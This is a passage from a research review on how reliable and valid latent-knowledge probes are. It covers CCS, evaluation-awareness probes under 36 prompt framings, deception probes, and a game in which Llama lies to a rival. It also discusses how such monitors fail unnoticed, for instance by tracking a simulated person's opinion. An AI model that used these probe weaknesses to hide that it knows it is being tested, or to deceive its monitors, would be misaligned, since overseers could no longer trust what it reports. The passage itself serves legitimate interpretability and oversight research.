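score = overall average + model + template + block + (model × template) + (model × block) + (template × block) + residual

The model term is how far a model's average score lies from the overall average. The model × template term is how much better or worse a model does with a template than the model's and template's averages would predict. The residual is whatever remains. The variance of each term is called a variance component, and the components add up to the total variance. The sum can also include terms for seeds and layers.

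The invented accuracies below show how a shift caused by the template differs from an interaction between model and template.

| Model | Shift only: template A | Shift only: template B | Interaction: template A | Interaction: template B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Y | 75 | 65 | 75 | 65 |
| Z | 70 | 60 | 70 | 70 |

In both cases, the average accuracy is 75% with template A and 65% with template B. When there is only a shift, every model scores 10 points lower with template B, and X still comes first. With the interaction, template B reverses the order, and all three models have the same average over the two templates. X's lead under template A is then no evidence of which model is better in general.

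An interaction like this is worse than random noise because it doesn't go away with more data. Noise shrinks as the number of test questions grows, and repeating the experiment can expose it by giving a different answer. A researcher who kept using template A would find X ahead of Y and Y ahead of Z on every new set of questions. Those results would not distinguish the two halves of the table. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, call a facet "hidden" when a study samples only one version of it, because the facet's effect is then mixed up with the differences the study is trying to measure.

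### The generalizability coefficient

The generalizability coefficient estimates how well a design would rank the models if the researcher drew new templates and new items. For k templates and n blocks, it is

G(k, n) = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × template)/k + σ²(model × block)/n + σ²(residual)/(kn)]

Each σ² is a variance component. The coefficient ranges from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between the models' scores in two such studies with separately drawn templates and items. Researchers often aim for 0.80. The formula omits the separate terms for template and block because a template that is equally hard for every model doesn't change the models' ranking.

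Suppose the components are 1 for the model, 4 for model × template, 0.4 for model × block and 2 for the residual.

| Templates | Blocks | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 4 + 0.4 + 2) | 0.14 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 / (1 + 4 + 0.04 + 0.2) | 0.19 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 / (1 + 4) | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1) | 0.59 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.01) | 0.80 |

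With a single template, even an unlimited number of test questions raises the coefficient only from 0.14 to 0.20. Twenty templates with a single block give a much higher coefficient.

The dependability coefficient is a stricter version of G for cases where the level of a score matters as well as the ranking, such as a claim that a probe is 85% accurate on some model. It also counts the template, block and template × block components as error, so it is never higher than G.

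Repeating a test with the same template can make the design look much better than it is. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains why, using essay marking, where two raters often agree closely because they mark answers to the same essay question. When a facet is held fixed, its interaction counts as part of the quantity being measured instead of as error. In the example above, a study with one fixed template and ten blocks has a coefficient of (1 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 0.04 + 0.2), or 0.95. If the template could have been different, the coefficient for the same data is 0.19.

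Real scores from language models show a milder form of this. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) studied models that rated how appropriate language learners' responses were. Repeated runs of the same model and prompt agreed well, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94. When the choice of prompt and model counted as error, the reliability coefficient for a single prompt-model combination fell to 0.74.

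### Which prompts are interchangeable?

The formula assumes that the templates are interchangeable, but that is partly a matter of judgement. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) propose a rule for deciding this before the analysis. A researcher should average over a facet if any version could replace another and the reported result doesn't name the version. If the result names the version, as in "two-shot accuracy" (accuracy with two worked examples in the prompt), each version needs its own analysis.

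In Li and Ni's main example, Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points less accurate than Llama-3.2-3B on a set of science questions without worked examples, but 16.6 points more accurate with two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals on four benchmarks, and in 15 of them the average still put one model ahead. The cause can be superficial. Llama's accuracy on the science questions dropped when the examples appeared inline, but not when they were given as earlier turns in a chat.

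*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly requires all prompt variants to measure the same thing, so its variants keep the task and answer format constant. For truth probes, "Is this review positive?" and "Did the reviewer like the film?" would meet this requirement, but a plain question and one that begins with a warning about common myths might not.

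### The same models under 36 framings

Noël applied generalizability theory to probes for evaluation awareness, or whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Such a probe's direction is the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that describe ordinary use. The method doesn't specify how to word either kind of prompt.

Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six ordinary ones, then paired each evaluation framing with each ordinary one to make 36 pairs. The evaluation framings included a safety exercise, a public leaderboard and a session watched by an oversight team. The ordinary ones included customer support and private chat. The task text inside the framings was byte-identical. Noël then scored the direction from each pair on the same 400 separate prompts, labelled as testing or ordinary use. The score is the largest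 distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Like the usual CCS accuracy, it ignores the probe's sign.

The main analysis used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows three of the 36 pairs, all with the oversight-team framing on the evaluation side. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Framing of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
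|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one using the third would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies reported correlations of opposite sign, both within this range. Noël cites this against the objection that the framings were unusually diverse, but it shows only that the range includes other researchers' results, not that a typical choice of framings would produce as much variation.

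With only four models, the correlations could be noise. Even if each correlation's sign were random, there would be an 83% chance that every evaluation framing showed both signs across its six partners. Noël therefore split the scoring items into halves and calculated the slope of score against model size separately in each. Across the 36 pairs, the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller number of items. For these four models, the slopes are therefore largely a stable result of the framing. They may not reflect a trend with size, because both halves used the same models and an oddity of the 3B model would appear in both.

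Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the total variance, and the coefficient for one framing pair and one sample of items was 0.018. Even unlimited items would raise the coefficient only to 0.021, because the model × framing component was 13.4 times the model × item component. That limit implies that the model × framing variance is about 47 times the model variance. With unlimited framings and the original four blocks of items, the coefficient would reach 0.541.

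The rankings show the same thing without variance components. Kendall's W measures agreement among a set of rankings, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). W was 0.066 for the four models under 36 framings. The median W was 0.740 in simulated designs of the same shape where the models really differed.

### Directions from different framings

The framing also changed the direction. Across ten models from four families, two directions built with the same framings on different halves of the items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built with different framings. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the ordinary one.

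The 0.9995 is weaker evidence about the concept than it may seem. Each framing surrounds the same task text on both sides, so most of the text's effect cancels in the subtraction, and a single item gave a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the full one. In another researcher's prompts, where the items varied more in wording, the cosine for a single item was only 0.14. Plain cosines can also exaggerate how differently two probes behave, but here the changes in score agree with the cosines.

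In the closest geometric comparison for truth probes, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that adding an instruction changed the truth direction much more than rewording an instruction did. On simple factual statements, the directions with and without the instruction were almost at right angles. The two prompts ended in different punctuation, but a version with matching full stops gave consistent results, so punctuation alone doesn't explain the difference. Noël's framings varied in both content and wording, so they can't be used to separate the two effects.

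### Where the figures of 9 and 56 framings come from

Noël estimates that a comparison between models would need about 9 framings to reach a coefficient of 0.80 under one set of assumptions, and about 56 under another. Neither estimate is a general rule for probes.

The figure of 9 framings is based on the models differing as much as their published scores suggest, an assumption Noël calls charitable. The published AUROC scores of the four Qwen2.5 models span 0.102, but when Noël averaged their scores over the framings, they spanned only 0.023. The published scores came from a single framing, so their spread probably includes some of the model × framing interaction that the extra framings are meant to remove. With the smaller spread, no number of framings would be enough with four blocks of items, because the coefficient levels off at 0.541. Even with unlimited items, the formula would require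 nearly 190 framings.

The 56 comes from an analysis that treats the two sides of each pair as separate facets. The 36 pairs contain only six evaluation framings, each used six times, so they carry less information than 36 independently written pairs would. Ignoring this raises the coefficient for the full design from 0.257 to 0.629. The evaluation framings also interacted with the models more strongly than the ordinary framings did, by an estimated factor of 7.4, although the interval runs from about 1 to 53. The 56 therefore refers to different evaluation framings, and pairing a few of them with many ordinary framings would not be enough. Noël gives little detail about the other assumptions behind this figure, so it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

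Both numbers concern rankings. A claim about the level of a model's score would need more framings, because the dependability coefficient was lower (0.014 for a single pair).

### Software choices that papers leave out

Noël also tried to reproduce a published pipeline and found that its description left several choices open, including which layers to search for the highest score, whether to drop the start-of-text token and blank tokens before averaging, whether to shorten long prompts, and which characters to use for line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the software, all consistent with the description, and added them to the design as another facet.

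The software accounted for 27.5% of the variance in this larger design, more than any other component, including model × framing, and roughly ten times the model's share. When differences between versions counted as error, the coefficient fell from 0.526 to 0.041.

Even the line endings in a prompt can affect the results. During the project, saving prompts to a spreadsheet format and reloading them left Windows-style line endings in the text. These changed how the text split into tokens, which alone reversed the sign of one of the main results. A paper probably wouldn't mention this detail, but anyone with the original code and exact prompt files could check it.

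### How far the result extends

The main design has only four models from one family, so the estimate of how much models differ is very uncertain. Noël later repeated the analysis on Qwen3 and OLMo-2, a family from a different developer. The table uses the same calculation for all three families, which gives Qwen2.5 a coefficient of 0.012 instead of the 0.018 above.

| | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | OLMo-2 |
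|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Correlation with size | −0.99 to +0.94 | −0.62 to +1.00 | −0.84 to +1.00 |
| Framing pairs with a positive correlation | 58% | 67% | 83% |
| Model's share of variance | 0.8% | 3.2% | 13.1% |
| Coefficient, one pair of framings | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.263 |
| Model × framing ÷ model × item | 13.4 | 7.7 | 2.1 |

Both signs appeared in every family, and the model × framing component was always larger than the model component. The sizes varied widely, with the model's share 16 times as large on OLMo-2 as on Qwen2.5. OLMo-2's components imply that about 10 framings would be enough, which supports the estimate of 9 for one family. Qwen3's much lower coefficient suggests it would need several times as many framings.

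A coefficient also depends on which models are compared. In a combined analysis of seven models from three families, the coefficient for comparing families with one pair of framings was 0.00002. Adding three SmolLM2 models, all smaller than 2 billion parameters, raised it to 0.640. The families now differed in size, which made them easier to tell apart, but the measurement itself hadn't improved. For this reason, Noël does not treat the 0.640 as a measure of reliability.

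Unlike CCS probes, Noël's directions come from labelled sets of prompts, so they have no random seed and no unsupervised loss that could settle on another feature. Noël's framings change only the text used to build the probe, whereas a CCS template usually changes the test text too. Evaluation awareness may also be unusually hard to measure, since *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes for it mostly respond to the format of benchmark questions.

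### What exists for truth probes

In the closest published analysis, which concerns deception, Natarajan and colleagues decomposed the variance in AUROC across their 2,000 probes, then repeated the analysis on a larger model.

| Source | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair used to train the probe | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

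The results for the two models are strikingly similar, but each analysis covers a single model, so neither can show what share of the variance belongs to the model or whether different instructions would rank models differently. The shares also depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. On Gemma they wrote 57 instruction pairs but tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, so the 2.7% for layer doesn't include the early layers, where probes often do worse.

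A probe's score can vary between prompts because the model's activations change or because the probe does, and retraining the probe for each prompt mixes the two effects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* separated them in a game where Llama-3.1-8B was supposed to tell a secret bit truthfully to an ally and lie about it to a rival. The probes were trained on conversations with the ally and tested on identifying the true bit in conversations with the rival. Across 14 versions of the system prompt, the AUROC of retrained probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The AUROC of a single probe, trained once on another version and left unchanged, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000.

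Under one version, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both were 100% accurate on new conversations with the ally. Most of the prompt's apparent effect therefore came from retraining the probe. But a retrained probe can also do better than an unchanged one. When probes trained on the stated bit were tested on a version where the model inferred the bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

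Burns and colleagues tested CCS on several models with several templates, which is the right kind of design for this question. But they reported only the spread across templates within each model and dataset, which averaged 3.2 points. That figure combines the effect of templates that are harder for every model with the effect of templates that change how the models rank.

The average CCS accuracies of the five models in the headline comparison have a variance of about 86 squared points. A standard deviation of 3.2 points corresponds to a variance of about 10. If the variance of 10 came entirely from model × template interaction, a rough estimate of the coefficient for a single template would be 86 / (86 + 10), or 0.89.

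This is far higher than anything Noël found for a single pair of framings. Some difference is to be expected, because the five models vary widely in design and training and each CCS probe learned from all of a dataset's templates together. The calculation ignores differences between datasets and uses an average spread, which hides the cases where templates mattered most. It suggests that the wording of a template is unlikely to reverse the order of UnifiedQA and GPT-J, which are 20 points apart, but that a change of template on any one dataset could easily reverse the order of RoBERTa and GPT-J, which differ by 0.4 points.

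## What do the usual ways of reporting results hide?

The published accuracy of a latent knowledge probe often doesn't show how many training runs failed or how much the researchers relied on labels. Most of the reporting choices behind this are defensible, and some make a paper's conclusion more convincing, but each limits what a reader can infer from the accuracy.

### The best of several runs

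For each CCS result, Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times from different random weights and kept the run with the lowest loss. Choosing by loss needs no labels, so it is legitimate in an unsupervised method. But the reader sees only one accuracy and can't tell whether the other nine runs scored similarly. To see how robust the method was, Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 probes and reported them all.

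This matters most when the runs fall into separate groups. In the experiment where Alice avoids saying "company", almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla-70B followed her on company texts and the rest mostly gave the correct topic. The effect of best-of-ten selection here would depend on which group has the lower loss. The table gives the chance that the selected probe has learned the distraction, under three simple assumptions.

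| Runs that learn the distraction | Loss unrelated to what the probe learns | Distraction always gives lower loss | Truth always gives lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Almost 0% |
| 45% | 45% | 99.7% | 0.03% |

If the loss separates the two groups, selecting a probe by its loss makes the results much more consistent, though they may be consistently wrong. If it doesn't, training ten probes and selecting one is no safer than training only one.

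None of the main CCS studies seems to report how accuracy varies with loss across runs, so the evidence on whether a lower loss means higher accuracy is indirect. Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss, and their proof extends to imperfect probes. Replacing the probe's output p with 1 − p for both halves of any chosen pairs reverses its answers on those pairs but leaves the symmetric loss unchanged. A low loss therefore can't guarantee accuracy, although the proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe or that a linear probe could represent it.

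A probe can also be accurate without having a low loss. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) tested alternative losses, and Farquhar and colleagues describe the resulting probes as more accurate than CCS, even though the probabilities they output cluster around 0.5. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5 has a CCS loss of 0.25, which is higher than the 0.2 it would get by always giving 0.4.

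Choosing the seed with the lowest loss is better justified for supervised probes, because their loss measures agreement with labels, but the benefit can still be small. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and compared the seed with the lowest validation loss to the median seed. Choosing the lowest-loss seed reduced test loss by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003 across probe types.

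### A mean and a standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation over seeds show that runs differ, but not how. Schouten and Bloem report both for 30 seeds, along with the minimum, median and maximum. On a dataset called ent_bank, CCS probes that read the full stop had a minimum accuracy of 48%, a median of 93% and a maximum of 94%, so at least half the runs scored 93% or 94%. A reader given only the mean of 82% and the standard deviation of 16 points might picture most runs spread between 66% and 98%.

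At least half of the runs therefore scored 93% or 94%, and the rest must have averaged about 70% to bring the mean down to 82%. No run reached 98%, and perhaps none scored close to 82%. Someone who trains one probe on this dataset will probably get a very good one, but has a substantial chance of getting a poor one and, without labels, can't tell which they have.

The paper's two tables don't always agree, however.

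| Dataset and token | Mean ± standard deviation (%) | Minimum, median, maximum (%) | Can both be true of the same runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ent_bank, full stop | 82 ± 16 | 48, 93, 94 | Yes |
| ent_bank, answer | 79 ± 10 | 84, 86, 87 | No |
| Film reviews, full stop | 87 ± 7 | 87, 88, 89 | No |

Runs that all scored at least 84% can't average 79%, and runs within about 2 points of each other can't have a standard deviation of 7 points. The tables presumably summarise different sets of runs or slightly different settings, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The ent_bank figures for the full stop are compatible, though they may not come from the same 30 probes either. The example still shows how a mean can mislead, but it is weak evidence about how often CCS fails on ent_bank.

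### Choosing the sign with test labels

Burns and colleagues used test labels to choose a probe's sign, which adds little to measured accuracy if the answers are unrelated to the truth. The accuracy of coin-flip answers to 400 balanced questions has a standard deviation of √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points. Its average distance from 50% is about 0.8 standard deviations, so choosing the better sign adds about two points on average. On COPA, which has only 200 test questions, it would add nearly three.

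Choosing the better labelling raises accuracy much more when the truth is prominent in the activations, as on the easy datasets where the untrained probes in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* averaged 75%. Random weights θ and −θ are equally likely and give opposite answers, so the same probes would have averaged 50% if their signs had been chosen at random. For example, if half of them scored 75% and half 25%, keeping the better labelling would raise the average to 75%. The information was already in the activations, but using a single bit from the labels to choose each probe's sign can raise average accuracy by 25 points.

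Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still cuts errors fivefold. This is a good defence of excellent probes, but not of mediocre ones. A probe with 78% accuracy makes 56% fewer errors than one with 50% accuracy, but only 12% fewer than one with 75%.

Burns took the high scores of random probes as further evidence that truth can be prominent, but doubted that most models and datasets would produce such scores. That doubt is reasonable because Roger used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%, so 75% isn't a general minimum for random probes.

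Choosing a probe's sign with labels is a fair way to measure how well it separates true from false statements. It doesn't show that the method works without labels, because an 85% accurate probe with the wrong sign is only 15% accurate. A few labels are usually enough to find the right sign. A majority vote on 25 labelled questions will pick it about 99% of the time for a probe that is 71% accurate, but only about 69% of the time for one that is 55% accurate. But labels may not exist for the questions people most want to use such a probe on. Bashkansky and colleagues used statements joined by "and" to make CCS fully unsupervised, an idea that Burns and colleagues had described but not tested.

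The choice of data used to set a probe's sign can also hide a failure. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate on most topics but only 10% accurate on company texts, where its output matches Alice's opinion instead. If the evaluation chooses whichever sign gives the higher accuracy for each group separately, it will report 90% for both and hide the failure. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by choosing the sign only on texts that weren't about companies.

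CCS papers don't all seem to follow the same rule. Schouten and Bloem report accuracies as low as 45%, which would be impossible if they had kept the better labelling on each test set. Their 48% could therefore correspond to 52% in the original experiments.

### Averages over datasets and templates

Averaging over datasets is a sensible way to compare methods, but it hides differences in how stable CCS is on each one. Schouten and Bloem report results at the answer token for nine datasets. The mean accuracies average 82%, and the standard deviations between seeds average 4 points. Five of the datasets showed no visible variation, while the standard deviations on the other four were between 6 and 14 points, so reporting only "82 ± 4" would wrongly suggest moderate variation on all nine.

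The spread across templates in the original experiments is an average of the same kind. An average spread of 3.2 points could mean that accuracy varied by 3.2 points on every dataset, or by 1 point on eight datasets and 12 points on two. The headline accuracy also leaves out T0.

A small error bar on an average can add to the false impression of stability. The 0.8-point limit that Burns and colleagues calculated covers variation from the choice of test questions, but not from the choice of seeds, templates or datasets. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and found that the variation between runs was about twice as large as the error bar usually quoted. That study didn't use probes, so the ratio may not carry over, but the usual error bar there also left out variation between seeds.

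Stacey and colleagues checked whether they could rely on a single seed for their main results. For one of their probes, tested on a different task from the one it was trained on, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.10 on one dataset and 0.05 for the average of three. They reasonably took this as support for their averages. But if the errors on the three datasets were independent, averaging alone would reduce 0.10 to about 0.06, so the smaller figure doesn't mean that the probe is more stable on any single dataset.

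### Layers, datasets and settings chosen with labels

Researchers also use labels to choose where and how to test a probe. This tends to raise the reported accuracy, so it weakens a claim that a method works but can strengthen a claim that it fails.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares CCS with a new method that searches for logically consistent labels that the language model can predict from one another. For CCS, the paper reports the highest accuracy over all layers and both signs, and notes that accuracy varies significantly by layer. This selection favoured CCS, but CCS still scored 10 points lower than the new method on a set of maths problems and 28 points lower on TruthfulQA, so the selection can't explain the new method's lead.

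The same CCS figures would be poor evidence that CCS works. If a probe had learned nothing at any of 32 layers, and errors at different layers were independent, picking the best layer and sign would give an average accuracy of about 56% on 400 questions. Errors at neighbouring layers are probably similar, which would lower this figure, but it would still be above the 52% expected from picking the better sign at a single layer. The spread printed next to the CCS accuracies, between ±0.001 and ±0.003, doesn't account for this selection because it describes results after the best layer has been picked.

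Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems, then used it for all their probes, including on harder versions of the task. They chose each unsupervised probe's sign to maximise AUROC, and included random probes as a baseline. Choosing the layer and sign this way favoured CCS, which makes its failures on the harder versions more convincing, although it might have done better on them at another layer.

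The choice of datasets has a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues used three of the original ten datasets, leaving out the rest for legal reasons or because CCS had done poorly on them. This suits their argument, since if a random word can make a probe fail on an easy dataset, it probably can on a hard one too. But their accuracies with ordinary prompts don't represent all ten datasets. Schouten and Bloem likewise tested the role of each loss only on datasets where CCS did well, so their explanation of why it works may not apply where it does poorly.

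Labels are also used, less obviously, to balance the data. Burns and colleagues gave each dataset equal numbers of the two answers, which also helps mean subtraction work as intended. Someone with unlabelled data can't ensure this balance. When Canavan and colleagues trained on maths solutions that were all correct, CCS and top-component clustering did significantly worse than with balanced data. When the solutions were all incorrect, both methods did about as well or better, which surprised the researchers. Balanced tests therefore hide the variation caused by different mixes of correct and incorrect answers, and the direction of that variation is hard to predict.

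Researchers can also use labels when they choose the settings of a loss. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* proposes losses that use no labels during training, but each has a setting that the researchers chose by measuring accuracy. They acknowledge that their losses therefore currently require labels. By contrast, Burns and colleagues report choosing the learning rate for CCS because it consistently gave a low unsupervised loss.

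### Training results without test loss

The original CCS paper opens with a histogram of the probabilities that a probe gave to COPA questions on UnifiedQA. The probabilities form two clear groups near 0 and 1, as they should if the probe is confident and consistent. The first version didn't mention that these were training questions, and the paper gave no loss for test questions. Burns acknowledged the omission, and the corrected caption identifies the training data.

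Roger repeated the experiment and found that many averaged probabilities on the test questions were near 0.5. The probe often classified both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false. In some cases accuracy was high even though the test loss was above 0.2, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4.

For example, suppose the correct answer is "Yes" and the probe gives p⁺ = 0.99 and p⁻ = 0.90. The consistency loss is 0.79 and the original confidence loss is 0.81, for a total of 1.60, which is eight times the loss of the constant answer. But the averaged prediction is ½(0.99 + 0.10) = 0.545, so the probe correctly answers "Yes". If 15% of pairs were like this and the rest had no loss, the average loss would be 0.24 and accuracy could still be 100%.

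A low training loss is weak evidence that a probe tracks truth when the probe has many weights and few training examples. With one template, COPA provides 300 training pairs, or 600 activation vectors, while each UnifiedQA vector has 1,024 numbers. A linear probe can then usually reach a loss near zero for almost any division of the training pairs, whether or not that division is related to truth. Training on all ten templates gives 6,000 vectors and makes this harder, but vectors from different wordings of the same question are likely to be similar.

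Regularisation also affects CCS results. Roger used a weight decay of 0.01, which penalises large weights, and found that removing it made the test loss much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues set weight decay to zero, so their results may slightly understate what CCS can do.

Burns replied that the distinction between training and test data matters less for an unsupervised method, because researchers can always add the questions they want answered to the training data. He also considered accuracy much more important than loss. His defence is fair when someone has a fixed batch of questions and wants only yes-or-no answers. It doesn't apply to a monitor that must classify each new text as it arrives, or to anyone who wants to use the probe's probabilities. Without labels, researchers can't measure accuracy, so the loss is one of the few available signs that something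 has gone wrong.

### Errors in the first code

Published accuracies also depend on code that may contain mistakes. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* lists separate faults for two versions of the original code. The code in the GitHub repository lacked the sigmoid and had an indentation error in the training loop that has since been fixed. According to Roger, the published experiments used a different version, distributed as a zip file. The missing sigmoid is therefore mainly a concern for later studies that built on the repository.

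The zip file had its own fault. For GPT-J, it added a space and an end-of-text token after the answer, where it should have added nothing. CCS reads the last token, and GPT-J's last layer is sensitive to what follows the answer, so this could have changed the model's published accuracy of 61.7%. The list doesn't give the size or direction of any change.

Some of the other faults are milder. The code calculated the mean activations before separating training from test questions, so the test texts influenced the normalisation and weren't entirely new to the method. This reveals no labels and probably changes little with 1,000 examples. According to the list, the code also scaled activations by vector length, not separately for each dimension as the paper originally described. The corrected paper describes scaling by average vector length.

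### What each kind of report supports

| Reported result | What a reader can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Run with the lowest loss out of ten | What the whole procedure achieved once | How often single runs fail, and whether another ten would agree |
| Mean and standard deviation over seeds | How much runs differ overall | Whether most runs are near the mean or in separate groups |
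| Minimum, median and maximum over seeds | A typical run and the worst one | How many runs were close to the worst |
| Better sign on the test labels | How well the probe separates true from false | Whether the sign could be found without labels |
| Average over datasets and templates | Performance on a similar mix | Which datasets or wordings cause failures |
| Best layer according to labels | An optimistic estimate of accuracy | Accuracy at a layer chosen without labels |
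| Training results only | How well training reduced the loss | Whether the probabilities are consistent on new questions |

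## Does a stable probe show that it has found what the model knows?

A probe can give the same answers every time and still detect something other than the model's knowledge. Test designers distinguish reliability, which means getting the same result on repetition, from validity, which means measuring the right thing.

Poor reliability limits validity. If probes from two seeds disagree on 30% of yes-or-no questions, their error rates average at least 15%. Agreement doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because two probes that agree on every question could both be wrong about half of them. The 15% minimum assumes that each question has the same correct answer for both probes, which is true for two seeds but not always for two wordings.

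### The probes that followed Alice

Farquhar and colleagues produced a clear example of stable but wrong probes by adding a person's opinion to prompts about film reviews. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then gives the review, states that Alice thinks it is positive or negative, and ends with either "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". They assigned Alice's opinions at random, so following her gives the right answer about half the time. They scored each probe against both the review's actual sentiment and Alice's opinion.

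CCS, top-component clustering and k-means on Chinchilla-70B all predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment. When the prompts ended in a random word instead, CCS learned the word with some seeds but not others, and that disagreement was a sign that something was wrong. The seeds didn't split this way with Alice's opinion, so checking whether they agreed would not have revealed the problem.

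Results were broadly similar on BoolQ and topic classification, and on T5-11B. On T5-FLAN-XXL, where the prompt gave Alice's opinion five times, the CCS seeds were more divided. When plotted, Chinchilla-70B's activations formed a group for each of Alice's two opinions, with smaller groups inside them for the review's sentiment, so the model still represented the sentiment, but less prominently than Alice's opinion.

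Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may detect only whether the word Alice used matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than her opinion as such. The table shows how a probe that did this would score.

| Review | Alice's opinion | p⁺ ("positive" text) | p⁻ ("negative" text) | Probe's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1 | 0 | Positive | Yes |
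| Positive | Negative | 0 | 1 | Negative | No |
| Negative | Positive | 1 | 0 | Positive | No |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 1 | Negative | Yes |

The CCS loss is zero in every row, although half the answers are wrong.

The probe is invalid under either explanation, but the difference matters for future methods because a more careful prompt could avoid word matching, while a feature that represents someone else's beliefs would be harder to exclude. An experiment could distinguish the two by having Alice say that she loved or hated the film, so that no word repeats. There is already some evidence that word matching isn't the full explanation. In the experiment where Alice avoids saying "company", she gives no opinion on the final text, yet many CCS seeds still followed her view.

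Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way as agreement between seeds. With ordinary prompts, CCS and top-component clustering agreed on more questions than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. This doesn't necessarily corroborate either method, because both start from the same contrast pairs, and both followed Alice's opinion when the prompts included it.

### Would stricter consistency tests help?

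CCS checks only that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. A better method might also check, for example, that "A and B" is never more probable than "A". Farquhar and colleagues expect such methods to avoid crude distractions like random words. But they speculate that the methods will still fail to distinguish the model's knowledge from the beliefs of people it simulates, because those beliefs can satisfy the same consistency rules.

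Burns suggested that only a few features would behave like knowledge, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because language models can represent a great many features. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

This argument is about what models probably contain, and the experiments don't settle it as long as word matching could also explain the results. Real people contradict themselves, so stricter consistency tests could exclude some simulated beliefs, but not those of a character who is perfectly consistent and mistaken about a fact.

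### Prominent features in more realistic data

Canavan and colleagues tested whether features other than truth cause similar failures in more realistic tasks. They compared several prompting methods with linear probes. The probes included CCS, top-component clustering, ensembles of up to 256 directions, and an "easy-to-hard" probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers.

In the task with pairs of maths solutions, adding a remark that a professor had reached one of the answers lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one randomly chosen solution instead changed the accuracy of most methods by at most 5 points, and changing the tense changed it by at most 2.

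A method can also be too stable, detecting the same feature even when the prompt asks about a different one. Another task used LIAR, a set of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The statements are labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two sets of labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the same was true of every method except ensembles of principal components. On a set of online comments, most methods tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

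Canavan and colleagues attribute these results to some features being more prominent than others, but they infer prominence from which feature the methods detect. An 8-billion-parameter model may also not know whether many of the political statements are true, so there may have been little knowledge to find. The maths results are stronger evidence because the same methods did better without the added feature.

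They also checked whether the methods were less confident about questions with no factual answer. They mixed maths solutions with political value judgements and calculated

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

with equal weight on the two kinds of text. This is 100% if every political claim gets the average maths score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods separated correct from incorrect maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none without full supervision reached a relative confidence of 60%. A low value can also mean that a method gave the two kinds of text different average scores, as CCS did, so the measure doesn't always indicate overconfidence.

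A test on computer commands had the opposite problem, with correct answers that existed but were almost all the same. Canavan and colleagues trained the unsupervised methods on command sequences, at least 99% of which were safe, then tested whether they ranked malicious sequences as more suspicious. On Llama 3.1 70B, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no labels to reveal them.

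### Surface wording and directions without content

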